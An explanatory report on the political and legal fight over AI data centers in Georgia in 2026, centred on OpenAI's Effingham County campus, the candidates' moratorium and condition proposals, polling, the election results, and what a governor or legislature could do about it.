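OpenAI announced on July 22, 2026, that it would build a data center on about 1,400 acres of an industrial park near Rincon, half an hour's drive from Savannah. Georgia Power is to supply 3,200 megawatts in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026). If it ran nonstop, the finished campus would use about as much electricity as 2.2 million average Georgia homes.

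The deal took about nine months. Georgia Power approached Effingham officials in fall 2025 on behalf of a large technology company seeking a site, according to The Current GA's *Anatomy of a secret coastal Georgia data center deal* (2026). In the spring, OpenAI paid to fly local officials to its data center in Abilene, Texas. A few weeks later, OpenAI and Georgia Power met privately with Governor Kemp, according to The Current GA's *As Effingham County data center plan advances, next step is state evaluation* (2026). The few county officials who knew about the talks had signed nondisclosure agreements, and the county held no public hearing. The night before the announcement, the county's development authority agreed to halve OpenAI's property taxes for 15 years.

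About 1,000 people came to an open house on July 23, and more than 10,000 signed a petition against the project. County commissioner Roger Burdette told angry residents that officials had kept quiet because "we didn't want to scare them away." Eric Johnson, a member of the development authority, said that "you can't have a public negotiation" and that residents would have rejected the project because of misinformation, according to The Current GA.

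Companies often want secrecy while they compare sites, but Johnson's explanation shows that officials expected the public to say no. Effingham's application for state review also left out basic facts such as water use and energy supply, because OpenAI had not yet prepared a formal site plan. Officials in Troup and Clayton counties filed forms for other data centers the same week and included estimates of tax revenue, daily water use and traffic. OpenAI nonetheless presented its project as a model of early community engagement, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026).

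The county's main argument was financial. The campus would employ 400 people when it opens in 2028 and 1,000 by 2032, according to AJC's *Tech giant OpenAI plans to build $20 billion data center near Georgia* (2026). An average Georgia data center has about 30 permanent employees, but even with 1,000 jobs, the investment comes to $20 million per job. The property tax matters more to the county, since OpenAI would become its largest taxpayer even at half the normal rate.

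County manager Tim Callanan expected the revenue to help abolish the county's property tax on owner-occupied homes as early as 2027, according to the Effingham County Industrial Development Authority's *Effingham County Leaders Announce Landmark OpenAI Data Center Investment* (2026). He estimated that the average homeowner's property taxes would fall by 40%. The 2027 date looks optimistic because the campus will not open until 2028.

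OpenAI also pledged $80 million for local needs over the life of the project and a public audit every year. It promised a closed-loop cooling system that would keep water use similar to an office building's. Water was a sensitive subject after a statewide drought earlier in the year.

OpenAI's promise that the project would not raise residents' rates is harder to accept as stated. The company said that PSC rules prevent Georgia Power from passing the project's costs on to existing customers, but the rules don't guarantee that a contract will cover every cost, and the safeguards in OpenAI's own contract do not apply after it ends.

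The project did not need a rezoning vote because the county's code already allowed data centers on the site. In August, the PSC cleared Georgia Power's contract to supply the project. OpenAI needed a regional impact review, limited to 30 days, followed by county checks of engineering, fire safety, stormwater and noise. Callanan expected few obstacles. Opponents searched old versions of the zoning ordinance for procedural errors that might support a lawsuit, according to AJC's *OpenAI in Georgia* (2026).

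If House Bill 1012 had become law, Effingham County could not have issued building permits until March 2027, more than seven months after the announcement. Residents would have had more time to press for conditions. But in the meantime, the county could have granted the tax break, Georgia Power could have signed the contract, and OpenAI could have finished its site plans. OpenAI might still have opened the first part of the campus in 2028.

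### Warnock's call and Kemp's defense of the industry

Warnock, a Democratic U.S. senator from Georgia, visited the site on August 28 and called for a statewide moratorium on data center construction, though he did not oppose data centers in principle. He argued that Congress was regulating AI too slowly, leaving states and communities in "a race to the bottom". He objected most to the secrecy of the Effingham deal.

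Senator Warnock's proposal would let the state lift the moratorium for a project that met five conditions, which his office lists in *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*. OpenAI's project would have failed at least one, a ban on nondisclosure agreements, and probably another, a ban on "sweetheart tax giveaways". Almost any developer would find it hard to meet the requirement that a data center cause no air or water pollution, because backup diesel generators pollute the air whenever they run, so the moratorium would be close to a ban if that requirement were read strictly.

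As a U.S. senator, Warnock has no vote in the General Assembly and no authority over local permits, but his support gave the idea a much more prominent backer than it had in January.

Kemp took the other side, according to *Warnock, Kemp clash over Georgia data center boom* (Teichner, 2026). Earlier in August, he had told business leaders in Gwinnett County that data centers would help the economy and national defense. He called the competition with China "a race we cannot afford to lose", according to *How Brian Kemp became the champion of Georgia’s data center future* (Bluestein, 2026). In July he had gone to the White House to promote an agreement meant to protect consumers from data centers' power costs.

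Kemp also said that "we're not trying to force them where people don't want them." Effingham does not fit that claim well, because its elected officials wanted the data center but many residents did not, and those residents had no chance to object before the deal.

Other governors were becoming more cautious, including some who had welcomed the industry. Abbott's audit in Texas and Hochul's order in New York were two examples. In Pennsylvania, Democratic governor Josh Shapiro imposed requirements that effectively block new projects facing local opposition, a year after celebrating a $20 billion Amazon investment in data centers there.

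### The candidates for governor

Romman ran for governor but did not win the Democratic nomination, which Bottoms, a former mayor of Atlanta, had won by early June. Bottoms' argument for a moratorium was similar to Romman's main one. In January, Romman wanted officials to study data centers' real effects on water, energy and revenue "instead of just projections", according to Axios' *Georgia emerges as a battleground over AI data centers* (2026). Bunch's *Where they stand* (2026) reports that Bottoms called a moratorium an "opportunity to reassess" and said there were "too many unknowns".

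Bottoms wanted to halt the development and construction of new data centers until officials had assessed their effects on electric bills, local utilities and communities. Taken literally, her proposal was broader than House Bill 1012, which would have let builders who already had permits continue. In September she said Georgia should not "take another step forward" until it fully understood the impact. Kemp called her proposal "insane" and had accused her in June of wanting "moratoriums on growth", according to Hallas.

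Rick Jackson, the Republican nominee and a businessman, opposed a statewide pause but did not defend the industry as Kemp did. He proposed five conditions for each project. They cover much the same ground as Warnock's:

| Subject | Warnock's conditions for lifting a moratorium | Jackson's conditions for approving a project |
|---|---|---|
| Utility costs | No increase in water or electric bills because of the data center | Developer pays the full cost of its utility use |
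| Public money | No "sweetheart" tax breaks | Analysis of financial benefits |
| Openness | No nondisclosure agreements | Transparency agreement on operations |
| Environment | No air or water pollution, and clear terms on noise and light | Strict environmental standards |
| Local support | Not listed | Required |

Warnock and Jackson would both have judged projects one at a time, so how strict the conditions were mattered more than the choice between a moratorium with exceptions and a set of conditions. Bottoms, by contrast, would have stopped new projects before setting the rules.

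Jackson's requirement of local support would have changed little in counties that already had to vote on a rezoning. It could have mattered a great deal in places like Effingham, where the code allowed data centers without such a vote. But it would also have raised the question of whose support counts there, since the commissioners and the development authority backed OpenAI while thousands signed a petition against it.

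Bluestein (2026) reported in *Bottoms, Jackson clash over data centers. Both have history with the industry* that both candidates had past ties to the industry. Jackson had invested in a large data center project in Texas, and his financial disclosure listed him as head of Datahub Developers. Records connect the company to a site in rural northeast Texas, where a local group was fighting the project. Jackson said the investment gave him firsthand knowledge of the industry.

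As mayor in 2018, Bottoms led Atlanta's economic development authority when it approved a tax break worth at least $1 million for Coda, a Georgia Tech office project that includes a data center. Coda's data center fits inside an office building, so it is not very comparable to a campus like OpenAI's. Jackson's tie to the industry was also more significant because he still had money in it, although a pause in Georgia would not have directly affected a project in Texas.

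On September 14, Bottoms called on Jackson to give up his data center investments. Jackson's campaign demanded the names of her past consulting clients. She said she would release them when he released his records.

The Georgia Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed House Bill 1012, endorsed Jackson that month and began a six-figure advertising campaign for data centers. It had also started looking for local leaders who wanted data centers.

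### The October poll

In an October poll for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 61% of likely voters opposed building more data centers for AI in Georgia, according to Donastorg (2026), in *AJC poll*. Opposition was 79% among Democrats and 47% among Republicans. Opponents' main concerns were the environment, the quality of life of people nearby, and the use of water and electricity. The University of Georgia's School of Public and International Affairs interviewed 1,000 likely voters by telephone from October 7 to 15, and the poll's margin of error was 3.1 percentage points.

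Opposition among all likely voters was well above half, even allowing for sampling error. The Republican figure is less precise because it comes from a smaller group. If Republicans made up 40% of the sample, for example, their margin of error would be about 5 points, which is too large to establish whether a majority of them opposed more data centers.

An earlier AJC poll, in April, found that nearly 53% of likely Republican primary voters and more than 75% of Democratic ones disapproved of a data center in their own community. Because that poll covered primary voters and was about their own communities, where people may be more likely to object, the lower Republican figure in October does not necessarily mean that Republicans had come to view the industry more favorably.

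A voter could also oppose more data centers, as 61% did, but prefer Jackson's conditions to a temporary ban. *Georgia voters share thoughts on race for governor, US Senate and issues* (Sabetai and Minshew, 2026) reported that the same poll showed Bottoms and Jackson in a deadlock, so some of the 61% must have sided with Jackson or not yet chosen a candidate.

### The November results

Bottoms won the election on November 3. Democrats also took control of the Georgia House for the first time in decades, while Republicans kept a narrow majority in the Senate. According to *Data centers face uphill battle with incoming Democratic governors* (Merino, 2026), voters in other states also elected Democratic governors who had promised to regulate data centers.

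Georgia had no data center referendum on the ballot, and Democrats did well across the country that year, so the result can't be read as a vote for a moratorium. In *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?*, Hansen (2026) reports that Brionté McCorkle, director of the advocacy group Georgia Conservation Voters, described voters' dislike of data centers as a proxy for their worries about the cost of living. Still, Bottoms's prominent promise of a pause did not stop her from winning.

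Democrats also won a 3–2 majority on the PSC after a campaign that drew on anger about data centers. *Georgia Dems turn data center backlash into fight for utility commission control* (Rowe, 2026) described that campaign in August. The day after the election, one of the winners, Shelia Edwards, said of a moratorium, "I think it should be longer than a year" (WSB-TV, *Newly elected PSC member supports data center moratorium*, 2026).

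Edwards cannot impose a moratorium through the PSC, because it does not approve individual data centers. The new majority could demand tougher terms in future contracts with large customers and be more skeptical of requests for new power plants. But it inherits nearly 10 gigawatts of approved capacity and cannot raise the minimum bills in contracts Georgia Power has already signed. Law360's *Ga. Utility Board Likely To Tighten Rules For Data Centers* cites experts who expect stricter rules but think legal limits and the slow pace of energy planning may reduce their near-term effect.

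The economy may also slow construction. After the election, Hansen reported that investors seemed anxious about companies tied to AI and the debt financing the building boom. If lenders became more cautious, developers might cancel even projects that no Georgia official had tried to stop.

### Bottoms's plans in December

On December 6, Bottoms spoke to legislators from both parties at a training session in Athens. She promised to sign an executive order pausing tax incentives for data centers and said she would urge lawmakers to repeal the sales tax exemption. She did not mention the moratorium, but her aides said she was still committed to it, according to *Data center crackdown emerges as Keisha Lance Bottoms’ first big test* (Bluestein, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026).

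Her focus on taxes made sense for an audience that would soon have to write a budget. Georgia's reserves had fallen from about $16.5 billion to $8.7 billion in two years, and income tax cuts had left the current budget $1.3 billion short, according to *Keisha Lance Bottoms pledges ‘meaningful steps’ despite budget challenges* (Wickert, 2026). Bottoms also wants to expand the state's pre-kindergarten program and Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes.

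Repealing the exemption would not close that gap quickly. The budget year ends in June 2027, only a few months after a repeal could pass. A repeal that let existing data centers keep their exemptions would also raise relatively little money at first.

A repeal could, however, slow construction for longer than the pause in House Bill 1012 would have. If Justice and Shepherd's estimate still holds, ending the exemption for new projects would eventually reduce building by up to about 30%, while an eight-month pause would mostly delay it. The tax change may therefore be the more effective of Bottoms's two proposals for limiting data centers in the long run, but it would give counties no extra time to write rules.

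### What a governor could halt alone

Bottoms could not impose the moratorium in House Bill 1012 by executive order, because local governments issue building permits under powers that the state constitution and state laws give them. The table shows who controls the main decisions and how much a Georgia governor could probably do without a new law.

| Decision | Who makes it | Could the governor halt it alone? |
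|---|---|---|
| Rezoning and building permits | Cities and counties | No |
| Local property tax breaks | Local governments and development authorities | No |
| Power contracts and new plants | Georgia Power, under PSC rules | No |
| Sales tax exemption | General Assembly, by law | Cannot repeal it; a freeze on new certificates is legally doubtful |
| Air and water permits | Environmental Protection Division | Possibly, if state law gives grounds for a delay |
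| A study by state agencies | Governor | Yes |

The executive order on tax incentives could therefore be narrower than it sounds. Schrock and colleagues point out that the sales tax exemption is part of the state tax code. Legislators tried to suspend it with a bill in 2024. If Bottoms told state officials to stop issuing new exemption certificates, a company that met the legal requirements could sue, arguing that a governor cannot suspend a law. She would have a stronger case for pausing any incentive that a state agency has discretion to refuse. She could not cancel a local tax break like the one Effingham's development authority gave OpenAI.

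A freeze on environmental permits would be the closest parallel to Hochul's Executive Order 62 in New York. A large data center usually needs an air permit for its backup generators, so freezing those permits could delay many big projects even after a county had approved them. But Hochul relied partly on New York's environmental review law. Bottoms would need a similar basis in Georgia law, and developers would probably challenge it in court.

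A governor could also try to delay large projects through the regional impact review they go through. Effingham had to wait for that review before starting its own evaluation, so a longer review could delay local approval. But the 30-day limit allows little delay, and a governor who ignored it to create an unofficial moratorium would risk a lawsuit. Requiring fuller answers about water and power before the review begins would be easier to defend, if the state's rules allow it.

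The law firm Eversheds Sutherland also questioned whether Bottoms could impose a statewide moratorium by executive action alone. According to Bluestein, Mitchell and colleagues, its lawyers thought a temporary or more targeted pause was possible, especially if she could agree with the legislature on "resource or ratepayer concerns".

Bottoms could order a study on her first day in office. Governor Mills ordered one in Maine after vetoing a moratorium. A study would address Bottoms's complaint that too little is known about data centers, though state agencies might need a new law to obtain confidential information from developers.

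### What a bill would need in 2027

A moratorium on local permits would need a new bill, since House Bill 1012 expired with the last legislature. It would need 91 votes in the House and 29 in the Senate. Bottoms would presumably sign it, whereas the 2026 bills faced a possible veto. The 2027 session opens on January 11 and is the first of a two-year term, so a bill that fails in the spring could come back in 2028.

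The House is no longer the main obstacle if its new Democratic majority supports a pause. Some Democrats may hesitate if their districts depend on construction jobs or property tax from data centers. In the Senate, the bill could pass with every Democrat and a few Republicans, but it would first have to reach the floor. Republican leaders can let it die in committee, as House Republicans did in 2026, and the Senate's majority leader has already dismissed a yearlong pause.

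Repealing the sales tax exemption has better prospects. Republican senators voted in 2026 to end the exemption for new data centers, although Hansen writes that Republicans blocked attempts to pause the incentives over the past two years. The House, then under Republican control, refused to end it. Democratic senators voted against Senate Bill 410, which combined the repeal with power contract terms that they considered too weak. If House Democrats passed a repeal with stronger protection for households, about a dozen Republican senators might also support the protection, judging by the number who signed on to Hufstetler's amendment in February.

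Hufstetler chairs the Senate Finance Committee, which would probably handle a repeal. He cautiously praised Bottoms's speech, saying he thought "she was trying to be bipartisan". Lieutenant Governor Jones, who helped prevent a vote on Hufstetler's amendment, will no longer preside over the Senate in January.

The two parties may still disagree over what to do with the money. In 2026, Senate Republicans wanted to use it for a deeper income tax cut, while Bottoms has plans for health care and education. The budget shortfall could make compromise easier, because both sides need revenue just to pay for what the state has already promised. Bottoms can also bargain with her veto, since Republicans need her signature on their own bills.

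A law protecting households could pass separately. The Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Next Chapter of Data Center Policy in Georgia* points out that PSC rules are easier than a law to adjust as forecasts change. But Republicans may now see more value in a law because they are losing control of the PSC. Democrats, who are gaining control, could leave the matter to the PSC or insist on a law stronger than House Bill 1063.

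To win Republican votes, a moratorium bill would probably have to be narrower than House Bill 1012. It could cover only large data centers and let a county opt out by public vote, consistent with Jackson's principle of local consent. It could also end the pause in each county that adopted its own rules. Such a bill would be easier to defend as a way to give local governments time, but it would do less to stop developers from moving to the most welcoming county.

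Legislators would also have to decide whether a pause should apply to OpenAI's campus. By the time a bill passed, the company might have all its permits for the first buildings but not for later ones. Exempting the whole campus would exclude from the pause the project that did the most to revive the idea. Without an exemption, a pause could delay the campus, and Georgia Power is counting on OpenAI to help pay for its new power plants. OpenAI's minimum payments would limit the cost to other customers only if its confidential contract required those payments even during a delay caused by the state.
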